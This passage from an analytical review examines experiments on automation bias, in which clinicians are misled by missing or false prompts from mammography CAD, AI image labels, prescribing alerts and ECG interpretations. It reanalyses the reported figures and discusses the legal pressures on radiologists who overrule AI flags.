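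Readers with the tool may also have been less willing to recall anyone. They recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including healthy women and women whose cancers the tool had marked correctly. A correct mark seems unlikely to make a reader miss a cancer, so the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers may reflect this general reluctance. The two women whom nobody with the tool recalled also fit this explanation. Their cancers were among the six that were probably invisible, so the readers who recalled them without the tool were probably reacting to something harmless.

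Subtracting 9 points from each loss gives a rough correction. The loss on unmarked cancers falls from 25 points to 16, and the loss on incorrectly marked cancers falls from 13 to 4. This may overcorrect, since the 9-point gap was not statistically significant and the tool itself may have made readers more cautious about recalling women.

The Taylor trial also suggests that the uncorrected figures are too high. It compared each reader's results with and without the tool, and sensitivity on the cancers the tool missed fell by only 2.3 points. Most of those cancers had marks in the wrong place. If the tool alone had caused the 13-point loss on such cancers in the later experiment, the trial should have found a similar loss. The corrected figures would predict a loss of 6 to 9 points, which is closer to the trial's result. The two experiments used different cancers, so their results need not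 match exactly, but 25 points is probably an overestimate of the effect of the missing marks.

Readers do not seem to have noticed how often the tool failed. After the experiment, the researchers asked them to compare the new cases with those in the trial, and 10 of the 20 replied. Four of the 10 thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, though the proportion had doubled. Eight thought the cases were as easy as the earlier ones or easier. Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. The new set did have fewer false marks, with only 12 healthy women marked, compared with 29 to 34 in each set of the trial. The paper's text gives the tool's specificity on the new set as 27%, but 18 unmarked normal cases out of 30 is 60%.

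In their conference abstract, Alberdi and colleagues call trust in blank images arguably rational, since nearly all women whose images are unmarked in ordinary screening are healthy. But in the experiment, nine of the 27 women with unmarked images had cancer. The readers had learned to trust blank images while using a more sensitive tool, and nobody told them the tool's performance had changed. The experiment therefore comes closest to showing what would happen if a familiar tool became worse without its users knowing.

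### A similar test with a deep-learning tool

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Nottingham experiment, which was published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial tool from Lunit. The tool scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored at least 10.

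Forty of the women had cancer. The tool had marked 26 of these cancers correctly and missed 14. Of the 20 healthy women, 14 had false-positive prompts and six had none. On the 14 missed cancers, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers found to between five and six.

That is a fall of 32 percentage points, or 45% of the unaided figure. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes unaided sensitivity as "32 percent higher", which confuses percentage points with percentages. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002. Taib's group used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each reader's two scores. With 10 readers, 0.002 is the lowest p-value the exact version of this test can give, and only if every reader's score moves in the same direction.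 So all 10 readers probably did worse with the tool.

Since each reader judged the cases both with and without the tool, the result can't be due to one group being less willing to recall women than another. Regression to the mean is also unlikely to explain it, because the researchers chose the cases by the tool's errors, not by how well readers had done on them. The main weakness of Taib's study is that every reader worked without the tool first. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish study, shares this weakness because it used the same order and six-week gap.

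If practice helped the readers in the second session, the true loss from the missing prompts would be larger than 32 points. But the readers may also have become less willing to recall women the second time, for reasons unrelated to the tool. The results for healthy women are consistent with this.

### Healthy women with false marks

For the 14 healthy women whose mammograms had false-positive prompts, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The median reader wanted to recall 11 of the 14 women without the tool and between eight and nine with it, although false marks might have been expected to increase recalls. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which six of the 10 readers marked something suspicious without the tool. When they used the tool, which displayed three false marks on that mammogram, only two did.

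This improvement has at least three possible explanations. Readers may have been stricter in the second session regardless of what the tool did. They may have found the scores reassuring, since the three marks in the example had scores of 35, 35 and 10, which look low on a scale that runs to 100. Or the absence of marks elsewhere in the breast may have reassured them. A reader worried about a harmless shadow there might have dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. If so, trusting unmarked areas made readers miss cancers but also spared some healthy women a recall.

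Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much of the lost sensitivity on missed cancers stricter reading could explain. The estimate assumes that stricter reading caused the whole change for healthy women, and that suspiciousness follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups of cases. A cutoff raised enough to reduce recalls of these healthy women from 79% to 61% would also reduce sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. The observed figure was 39%, so general strictness would leave about 12 of the 32 percentage points unexplained. This figure is only a rough guide because the calculation applies one cutoff to marked and unmarked areas alike and uses median scores from only 10 readers.

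A better check is the readers' sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the tool marked correctly. If the readers had simply become stricter, their sensitivity should have fallen on these cancers too. Anyone using the study as evidence about a product should compare sensitivity on these cancers with sensitivity on the ones the tool missed.

In this experiment, false marks did not add to the readers' own false alarms. But the median reader had a specificity of 39%, and so still recalled about six in ten of these healthy women. This weakens Hall's argument that false-positive prompts are comparatively low-risk because the radiologists maintained "good specificity".

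Readers also took longer on cases with more prompts, with a median of 25 seconds for cases with none and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The prompts may not have caused all of this difference, because images with many prompts probably also contain more that a reader would want to examine anyway. The researchers recommend that vendors minimise missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false prompts, but without adding prompts that would slow reading. With a fixed algorithm these aims conflict, because lowering the threshold to mark more cancers also marks more healthy tissue.

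### Where the readers looked

The eye-tracking cameras recorded fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without the tool and 0.44 with it (p = 0.03). Over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation.

Readers' fixations also became slightly shorter in one group of cases, from an average of 0.56 seconds to 0.54, but published accounts disagree about which group. AuntMinnie attributes the change to the missed cancers. So does the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, who writes that readers looked less often and for less time at the cases containing cancer. The researchers' own abstract attributes it to the healthy women with false-positive prompts. A passage that Hall quotes from the *Radiology* paper agrees with the abstract,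 since it interprets the finding as a quicker and more superficial review of false prompts. The shorter fixations therefore belong to the false-positive cases. (Hall gives the figures as 54 and 56 seconds, which is a misprint.)

A change of 0.03 fixations per second is too small to support Pesapane's claim that the eye-tracking data explained why sensitivity fell. Readers could have missed nearly half of the cancers they had previously found because they searched less, because they saw the cancers but judged them differently, or both. Separating these explanations requires a different kind of experiment.

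Familiarity could also have changed the eye movements. In *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 readers on 60 mammograms. Fixations were shortest on cases that were easy for both radiologists and an AI model, and longest on cases that were difficult for both. Taib's group compared the same cases across two sessions, so differences in difficulty between cases can't explain their result, but a case might still feel easier the second time. But the *Radiology* paper reports that readers' fixations changed only when the tool was wrong, and familiarity should have affected the correctly marked cancers as well. The comparison is less informative for healthy women without prompts, because the set contained only six.

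### What the two experiments have in common

The tools in these experiments have little in common technically, but readers' decisions changed in similar ways. For the 20 cancers that the older tool marked incorrectly or not at all, readers' sensitivity was 57% without prompts and 39% with them. For the 14 cancers that the newer tool missed, it was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. The matching 39% is a coincidence, and one figure is an average while the other is a median. In both experiments, readers also recalled fewer healthy women when they had the tool.

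The earlier result could reflect an imbalance between groups of readers, and the Nottingham result could reflect the fixed order. Because neither weakness can explain both results, the two studies together are more convincing than either alone, at least about the direction of the effect. They don't give a reliable estimate of its size, because each relies on a small number of cancers missed by a single product.

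Experience did not protect the readers in either study. The Nottingham readers were experienced in mammography but had little exposure to AI support, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Greater familiarity could help readers learn where a tool fails or make them trust it more. In an editorial on the study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna emphasises the second possibility. Hall quotes her warning that radiologists used to a good AI system may overlook changes in its performance after a software update. The 2004 questionnaires support her concern, since readers who knew the older tool well failed to notice that it was missing twice the usual share of cancers. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its own system and that researchers study how automation bias affects radiologists in training. In a second editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine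 Giess argue that researchers should evaluate the complete diagnostic system, not only the algorithm.

Pesapane contrasts the Nottingham result with another *Radiology* study, published a week later, in which AI support brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. He concludes that the human reader explains the difference, but the mix of cases could also explain it. The Nottingham figure covers only cancers that the tool missed, while a detection rate covers all cancers, most of which a good tool marks correctly. By the formula for net change in sensitivity, the same readers could produce both results.

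Outside breast imaging, recent experiments on automation bias do not always test missing prompts, even when their titles sound general. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers judge 20 brain scans with and without AI, and its main finding on automation bias concerns false-positive prompts. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot with three readers of chest X-rays, simulated the tool's marks and limited its main analysis to correct ones. Neither result shows whether readers miss disease because the tool marked nothing.

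### From the laboratory to the clinic

Neither mammography experiment can show how often missing prompts cause readers to miss cancers in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the tools had missed. The older tool had missed 67% of the cancers in its test set and the newer one 35%. In the screening example from the first section, a tool with 90% sensitivity misses six cancers among 10,000 women. If readers' sensitivity on those six fell by 18 points, as in the earlier experiment, they would miss about one more cancer, or about two more if it fell by 32 points. Any extra cancers that readers found among the 54 that the tool marked would offset that loss.

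Even these figures apply to the clinic only if readers respond to an unmarked image there as they did with an enriched test set. In a study led by Iris Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles, an AI tool classified 58.2% of standard digital mammograms and 68.1% of three-dimensional ones as low risk, and these classifications were rarely wrong (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). A radiologist using such a tool would get a reassuring result for most women and would seldom find a reason to doubt it.

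The cancers that the AI missed in Chen's study were commonly smaller and had not spread microscopically to the lymph nodes. Such cancers may be less advanced than average, but false reassurance still gives them time to grow. To estimate the harm to patients, researchers would need to know how many cancers readers miss because the AI gave no prompt, how much later doctors diagnose those cancers, and at what stage.

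## Testing what false prompts do

The two mammography experiments on missing prompts also included healthy women whose mammograms the tool had falsely marked. Readers with the tool recalled no more of these women than readers without it. In other experiments, false prompts did mislead clinicians, sometimes badly. Radiologists put mammograms in the wrong category after a tool suggested it, and ordered follow-up scans for healthy lungs and arteries. These experiments differed in what the tool displayed, how experienced the readers were, and how much the researchers had encouraged them to trust it.

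### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. BI-RADS is the standard scale for reporting breast images, and its main categories run from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer). Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

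| Readers | Number | Average experience of mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so these falls of 37 to 60 percentage points do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, credits the experiment with strong internal validity because the same readers judged both groups of cases. But the two groups contained different cases, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have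 been harder.

Difficulty probably doesn't explain everything, though. When the suggestion was right, radiologists with five months of experience scored almost as well as those with nearly 11 years. That would be surprising if they had all been judging for themselves.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the harm. It assumes that readers adopt the suggestion in a share *f* of cases and judge the rest alone, with an accuracy *a* that is the same for both groups of cases. They are then correct in *f* + (1 − *f*)*a* of cases when the suggestion is right and in (1 − *f*)*a* when it is wrong. The difference between these is *f*, so the inexperienced readers adopted about 60% of suggestions and the very experienced ones 37%. Their accuracy alone would have been 49% and 72%. On these figures, wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced readers' accuracy by about 30 points and the very experienced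 readers' by about 27. The very experienced readers adopted fewer suggestions, but each wrong one they adopted was more likely to replace a correct answer.

If the model is right, the inexperienced readers also read more of the 40 mammograms correctly with the suggestions (62%) than they would have alone (49%), even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The very experienced readers would have gained nothing. These estimates rest on an untested assumption, and only a session without suggestions could confirm them.

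The accuracy figures also mix two kinds of error. A suggested category that is too high acts like a false-positive prompt, while one that is too low reassures the reader, as a missing prompt does. The study's abstract does not break down the 12 wrong suggestions by kind. It does give an index of bias towards suggestions that were too high, which averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. So experience did reduce the effect of false prompts in particular. But a wrong category does not always change the woman's care. For example, she would normally have a biopsy whether she was placed in category 4 or category 5.

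### Wrong labels on chest X-rays

An experiment at Rhode Island Hospital included an unaided reading, which Dratsch's experiment lacked. Six radiologists with one to 14 years' experience read X-rays of 90 patients, half of whom had lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the same X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first alone and then with what they believed were three different AI programs.

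The researchers had written the AI's results themselves and used the same set in all three AI sessions. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The label was wrong for 12 patients, eight healthy and four with cancer. In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be deleted. In the other two, they said the results would stay in the patient's file, and in one of these a box also outlined the suspicious area on every image labelled abnormal. The findings come from five radiologists, because the researchers excluded a sixth who had seen through the cover story.

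| Session | Healthy patients wrongly labelled abnormal: sent for CT | Cancer patients wrongly labelled normal: not sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result kept, no box | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Errors increased in both directions, and the radiologists also became more accurate on the patients whose labels were right. The labels must have changed their decisions, because a general change in how readily they ordered scans would have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

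The size of the effect is much less certain. Five radiologists each judged eight healthy patients, which gave only 40 decisions per session, and the 95% confidence interval for the unaided figure of 51.4% runs from 19.4% to 82.3%. The four cancers gave only 20 decisions per session. The researchers deliberately put wrong labels on cases that radiologists were likely to get right, so the miss rate of 2.7% could hardly have been lower.

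The differences between the three AI sessions are even less robust. Keeping the result in the file instead of deleting it raised unnecessary scans from 80.5% to 86.0%, which is statistically significant (p = 0.03) but amounts to about two decisions out of 40. Keeping the result did not significantly affect missed cancers (p = 0.13).

Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with boxes (p = 0.04), a difference of two or three decisions out of 20. This is odd because the AI had labelled these patients normal, so their images had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, which the radiologists could then spend on the images without one. Practice is an equally good explanation, since the session with boxes always came last. For healthy patients, the boxes made no significant difference to errors (p = 0.19), although the paper's key points include the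 claim that boxes reduced both kinds of error.

### Whether experience protects

The brain-scan experiment mentioned earlier, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used false marks from a real product. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that may burst. Ten of the 20 scans had at least one false mark. Each reader saw some scans first with the marks and others first without them, so practice cannot explain the results.

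Three of the nine readers were residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology experience. They were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgements of the falsely marked places without the AI, but in only seven with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine without the AI to 21 with it. The number of confident judgements that there was no aneurysm fell less among the three board-certified radiologists, from 18 to 14, and stayed at 19 among the three neuroradiologists. The false marks significantly raised suspicion only among the residents.

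About 2% of people have such an aneurysm, and the paper estimates that a tool with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% would falsely flag about 162 of every 1,000 people scanned. If residents ordered an extra MRI for 40% of them, as in the experiment, they would order about 65 unnecessary scans, unless a senior colleague stopped them. But the residents found all the real aneurysms with the AI and only 69% without it, so a hospital that hid the marks from its residents to avoid false alarms would also lose this benefit.

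In both Dratsch's experiment and the aneurysm study, experience gave some protection against false prompts. But each had very few experts (five and three), and neither assigned experience at random, so other differences between the groups, such as confidence, may have contributed. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch's inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of 10 and their own skill a score of two. The context for Dratsch's headline figures is also that 22 of the 27 radiologists belonged to groups averaging 13 months' experience or less.

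Experience seems to protect readers less well against missing prompts than against false ones. The veteran readers tested by Taib and colleagues readily dismissed false marks but still missed many more of the unprompted cancers. An expert can often see that a falsely marked area is harmless, but has no mark to check when the AI fails to flag a cancer.

### Second readers who overruled the AI

In many screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI tool replaces the first reader. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, they saw boxes drawn by the first reader, which was either the AI or one of five other radiologists, and they could accept the boxes, dismiss them or add their own.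 The boxes looked the same whatever their source. For a random half of the cases, the researchers told the second reader who or what had drawn them.

The second readers corrected the AI more effectively than they corrected their colleagues. After allowing for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when that opinion came from the AI (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). The researchers found this was mainly because second readers removed the AI's false marks.

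The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, which could explain why this result looks like the reverse of automation bias. Two experts reviewed the AI's 304 false marks and found 23 on tissue with no visible abnormality, which a radiologist would be unlikely to mark. Sánchez describes another experiment that removed this difference by giving physicians the same wrong advice and attributing it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

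Sossavi and colleagues also report that second readers made corrections in 19.1% of cases when they knew the first reader's identity, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. The abstract presents this difference as the effect of disclosing that the first reader was AI, but the two figures appear to cover every case, including those a human read first. The percentages correspond to 84 and 60 out of 440 readings, and two sets of 440 account for all 880 readings made by four radiologists reading 220 cases. The results suggest that knowing the source makes second readers more critical, but not that they are especially suspicious of AI.

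This scrutiny did not remove the harm either. The AI alone had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the human first readers. Second readers raised the AI's figure to 79.5%, but the final specificity was still higher, at 83.6%, when a human read first. (The abstract gives 79.5% as the AI's specificity, but the results section identifies it as the final figure after the second reading.) Adjusted to the proportion of cancers in ordinary screening, these results would mean recalling 208 women per 1,000 with the AI as first reader and 168 with a human. Both rates are very high, partly because the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare, so the difference between them is more useful than either figure.

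The study had no condition in which the second readers worked without boxes, so it cannot show how many of the final false alarms the boxes caused. It shows only that a reader can be more sceptical of an AI tool than of a colleague and still accept many of the tool's mistakes.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that readers who see many marks learn to give each one little weight, but trust a single verdict on the whole case more. The older CAD tool had shown its users many marks, nearly all of them false. Dratsch's radiologists saw one category per mammogram, and errors could appear only after 10 correct ones in a row.

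That run of correct answers may matter more than the number of prompts. In all three experiments that found clear harm, the researchers had given readers reasons to trust the tool. Before the aneurysm study began, readers saw five examples in which the AI was right. The Rhode Island researchers told their radiologists that each program scored above 0.85 for accuracy, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Sossavi's second readers, by contrast, received a one-page summary that included the AI's common mistakes. This pattern suggests that trust in the tool may contribute to the harm, but the studies also differed in many other ways, and none varied readers' trust while keeping the prompts the same.

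False prompts can also add fewer false alarms when readers already raise many without the tool. Without it, Taib's readers wanted to recall 79% of the healthy women whose mammograms had false marks, which left little room for an increase. This can't explain why false marks didn't increase recalls in the earlier experiment by Alberdi's group, in which readers without the tool recalled only 13% of such women and readers with it even fewer.

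Another explanation, which Sánchez presents as a hypothesis, is that clinicians can easily check a flag on a particular spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnostic conclusion takes almost as much reasoning as reaching one. The experiments support only part of this. In the Rhode Island experiment, radiologists with boxes still sent 80.5% of the wrongly labelled healthy patients for CT, compared with 51.4% when they read alone. If knowing where to look were enough, the boxes should have removed most of the unnecessary scans. The aneurysm tool also marked exact locations, and the residents still followed it. Even Dratsch's system gave more than a conclusion, since RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* shows its interface with a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image that readers could turn on and off.

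Whether readers dismiss a false mark seems to depend on whether they can tell, after looking, that the marked spot is harmless. All the marks in Sossavi's study had the same form, yet second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications (calcium deposits), 46% on tiny ones and only 21% on benign masses. Large calcifications often have a typical harmless appearance, while a benign mass can look much like a cancer on a mammogram, and it may take an ultrasound scan to tell which it is.

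The same idea helps explain why experience protects against false prompts. The false marks in the aneurysm study fell on loops in arteries, small branches, and funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins. A neuroradiologist sees these regularly, but a first-year resident may not yet know them. For the resident, such a mark is hardly easier to check than a verdict on the whole scan.

Some wrong prompts are hard for anyone to check. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's suggested category, and then with the category and a heatmap. The researchers had shifted 30% of the categories by one step, and the radiologists often followed the wrong ones. A heatmap can direct a reader to the right shadow but helps little in deciding whether it belongs in category 3 or 4.

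To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same false finding to different readers as a mark, as a label on the whole case, or as both. They would also have to vary readers' earlier experience with the tool, so that some had seen it succeed repeatedly and others had often seen it fail. Until someone does this, a buyer should not assume that a new tool's false prompts will be harmless just because readers ignored those from older tools. The safest guide is to test the product's own false prompts, on its own display, with the least experienced people who will use it.

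### The legal risk of overruling a flag

A radiologist may also follow a prompt without believing it. Two readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even when they doubted it was an aneurysm. One added that a positive AI result unsettles referring doctors, so the radiologist has to justify any disagreement with it.

Mock-juror experiments suggest there is some basis for this worry. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes one published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented malpractice cases. The radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one case and lung cancer in the other. The researchers varied whether an AI tool had been involved, whether it had detected the problem, and whether participants learned how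 often it was wrong.

In the brain bleed case, 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had detected it. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a similar but smaller effect in the lung cancer case, where 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, compared with about 65% when the AI had missed it or there was no AI. The difference between an AI that found the disease and one that missed it was statistically significant in both cases.

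Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. Of those told, 34.0% sided with the patient in the case of a brain bleed that both the AI and the radiologist had missed, and 56.4% did so in the cancer case. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that without this information people tend to think of AI as "magic".

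In all of these scenarios the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist, so nobody judged a radiologist who had correctly dismissed a false flag. Such a radiologist would have little reason to fear a lawsuit, but radiologists must decide before they know which flags are false. If they wrongly dismiss a flag, jurors may treat them more harshly than if they had not used AI, while ordering an unnecessary scan probably carries a much smaller legal risk. Radiologists who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to follow doubtful flags, even though most of them are false.

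It is harder to establish whether this changes what radiologists do. The Rhode Island experiment tested it most directly by comparing kept and deleted results, and found the difference of about two decisions described above. The radiologists knew they were taking part in research and could not be sued, so the effect in practice may be larger. The same limitation applies to the aneurysm study, in which neuroradiologists did not order more scans for falsely marked findings but might do so at work. Sánchez calls the idea that AI increases defensive testing an untested hypothesis. He also cites a report from September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

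A radiologist who follows a false prompt out of legal caution may have judged the evidence correctly, so this is not automation bias, but the patient still gets an unnecessary scan. A study can distinguish the two by asking readers both how likely they think disease is and what they would do, as the aneurysm researchers did. If a prompt changes the action but not the estimate, teaching readers about the tool's errors is unlikely to help much, and the hospital may need clearer rules on when readers can safely overrule the tool.

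How radiologists use the tool may also affect whether jurors find them at fault. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a later experiment by the same team. According to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, it used the same brain-bleed case, and the AI had flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed. Of the mock jurors, 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes this as a trade-off, since reading every scan twice takes longer.

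### What a dismissed prompt still costs

A false prompt takes up a reader's time even when the reader rightly dismisses it, and the reader may have to spend more time explaining the decision in the report. Taib's readers took longer over mammograms with more prompts. Reading with AI isn't always slower, though. Readers in the aneurysm study averaged 136 seconds per scan with the AI and 179 without it, although half the scans had false marks. But the researchers had told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images, and they may have saved some of that time by searching the rest of the scan less carefully. Several readers said that having the AI encouraged complacency.

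A false prompt can also burden the patient. If the AI's result remains in the file, the patient or another doctor may find a warning that the radiologist rejected and ask for further tests.

The most serious risk of false prompts is that readers who are used to dismissing them may dismiss a true one. In Sossavi's study, second readers rejected the AI's marks on 13 real cancers, roughly 8% of the cancers it had marked. They did not reject any cancer that a human first reader had marked. The rejected cancers were mostly small masses or subtle differences between the breasts, with a median size of 11 millimetres. In one case, the AI had marked a cancer in the right breast and a harmless spot in the left, and the second reader dismissed the cancer.

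The researchers suggest that too many false alarms may have contributed to the 13 rejections, along with subtle tumours and boxes that fitted them badly. The second readers might also have missed some of these cancers without AI, which the study did not test. But the rejections illustrate the problem with judging a tool only by whether readers resist its false prompts, because a reader who dismissed every prompt would pass that test and gain nothing from the tool.

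## Testing tools that advise on diagnosis and treatment

Researchers can test tools that give advice, such as prescribing software, ECG machines and language models, in much the same way as tools that mark images. They compare the decisions clinicians make when they get right advice, wrong advice and no advice. Few published studies include all three conditions. Studies also count automation bias in different ways. In one experiment on ear infections, the same results give a rate of 3% or 75%, depending on the counting rule.

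### Missing and false alerts in prescribing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient had a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was clearly unsafe as ordered. For three patients, the software gave an alert when the student entered the unsafe order. For another three, it gave no alert for the unsafe order and warned against a safe medicine instead. For the last three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking. The researchers randomised which patient appeared in which condition, so the patients with wrong alerts were no harder than the others.

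| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe order | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts therefore raised omission errors by 28.7 percentage points and commission errors by 56.9 percentage points. These increases appear in the paper as "28.7% more" and "56.9% more" errors, which understates them. In relative terms, students missed 58% more unsafe orders and wrongly left out almost nine times as many safe medicines.

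Correct alerts helped students more than missing alerts hurt them, because students working alone missed about half of the unsafe orders. By the formula for net change in sensitivity, software with these effects would reduce missed errors if it caught more than about 41% of all errors. That calculation doesn't count patients who would go without a medicine they needed because of a false alert.

However, whenever the software missed the unsafe order, it also gave a false alert about something else. The missing alerts therefore resemble incorrectly marked cancers more than unmarked ones. A student who had just dealt with a false alert may have assumed that the problem with that patient was solved. Measuring the effect of a missing alert alone would require another condition in which the software checks the prescriptions, misses the unsafe order and gives no alerts.

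The students could check any alert far more easily than a radiologist can check a mark. Each alert linked to a standard drug reference, and the researchers had told the students to double-check alerts and to believe the reference if the two disagreed. Lyell and colleagues expected more mistakes when there was more to check, so they provided 17 relevant pieces of information about some patients and only six about others. With wrong alerts, students missed the unsafe order for 75.0% of the complex patients and 79.2% of the simple ones, but the difference was not significant. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation made no significant difference either. However, students without alerts also missed about as many unsafe orders for simple patients (45.8%) as for complex ones (48.3%). The extra information had apparently not made the errors harder to find, so we can't tell from this experiment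 whether the difficulty of checking matters.

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that medical students checked the safety of their prescriptions less when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, students who checked less made more errors. This second finding is a correlation, and the students who checked more may also have been more careful or known more about the drugs.

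In the 2017 experiment, students also overrode a correct alert for 8.3% of patients, giving reasons such as "patient usual dose". This is automation neglect, and detecting it requires an experiment that includes correct alerts.

### Wrong ECG readings

Because ECG machines routinely print a suggested diagnosis, researchers can look for the effects of wrong advice in patients' records. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) examined the ECGs of 988 adults in Swedish primary care for whom the computer had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. Both can lead a doctor to prescribe anticoagulants, which reduce the risk of stroke but can cause serious bleeding. Experts judged 89 of the computer's readings (9%) wrong. The primary care doctor's own interpretation was on record for 77 of these patients,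 and in 36 cases (47%) the doctor had accepted the computer's mistake. Twelve patients started anticoagulants as a result. None had a major bleed on record, and five later had the diagnosis corrected.

These doctors had more reason to trust the computer than a mammogram reader has to trust a mark. About 10 in 11 of its reports of the two disorders were right, whereas only one marked woman in 75 had cancer in the first section's screening example. The 47% also doesn't measure automation bias, because some of the doctors would have misread the same ECGs without the computer's report. Several of the ECGs were difficult. A cardiologist corrected the diagnosis in all nine cases where the doctor consulted one.

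The study could not detect missing prompts because it included only patients for whom the computer had reported a disorder. Finding them would have required rereading the ECGs recorded from the other 12,000 or so patients in the same six months.

Such figures are easily confused. For example, two accounts of an earlier hospital study by Bogun and colleagues (2004) seem to differ. Lindow and colleagues report that doctors left 24% of 382 wrong readings uncorrected, and that the misdiagnosis changed treatment in 42% of patients. *Black Box Warning* says that the wrong readings led to unnecessary drugs in 10%. The two accounts agree if the 42% refers only to patients whose reading nobody corrected, since 42% of 24% is about 10%.

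Showing that the computer's printed reading causes mistakes requires an experiment. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues (2003), in which internal medicine residents read one set of ECGs with the computer's interpretation and an equally difficult set without it. A correct interpretation raised the share of ECGs the residents read correctly from 53% to 68%, and an incorrect one lowered it from 57% to 48%.

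The residents' unaided scores of 53% and 57% suggest that the ECGs the computer misread were no harder for people than the others, unlike the cancers that CAD tools miss. Correct printed readings raised the residents' scores by 15 points and incorrect ones lowered them by nine, so the readings would improve the residents' average as long as the computer was right more than about 38% of the time.

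In simulated cases used by Hillson and colleagues (1995), only 24% of primary care doctors corrected one wrong rhythm reading and only 10% corrected another, according to Lindow and colleagues. But like the 47% in Sweden, these figures partly reflect mistakes that the doctors would have made alone. The same doctors read ECGs 25% faster with the computer's help and reached the correct clinical diagnosis more often.

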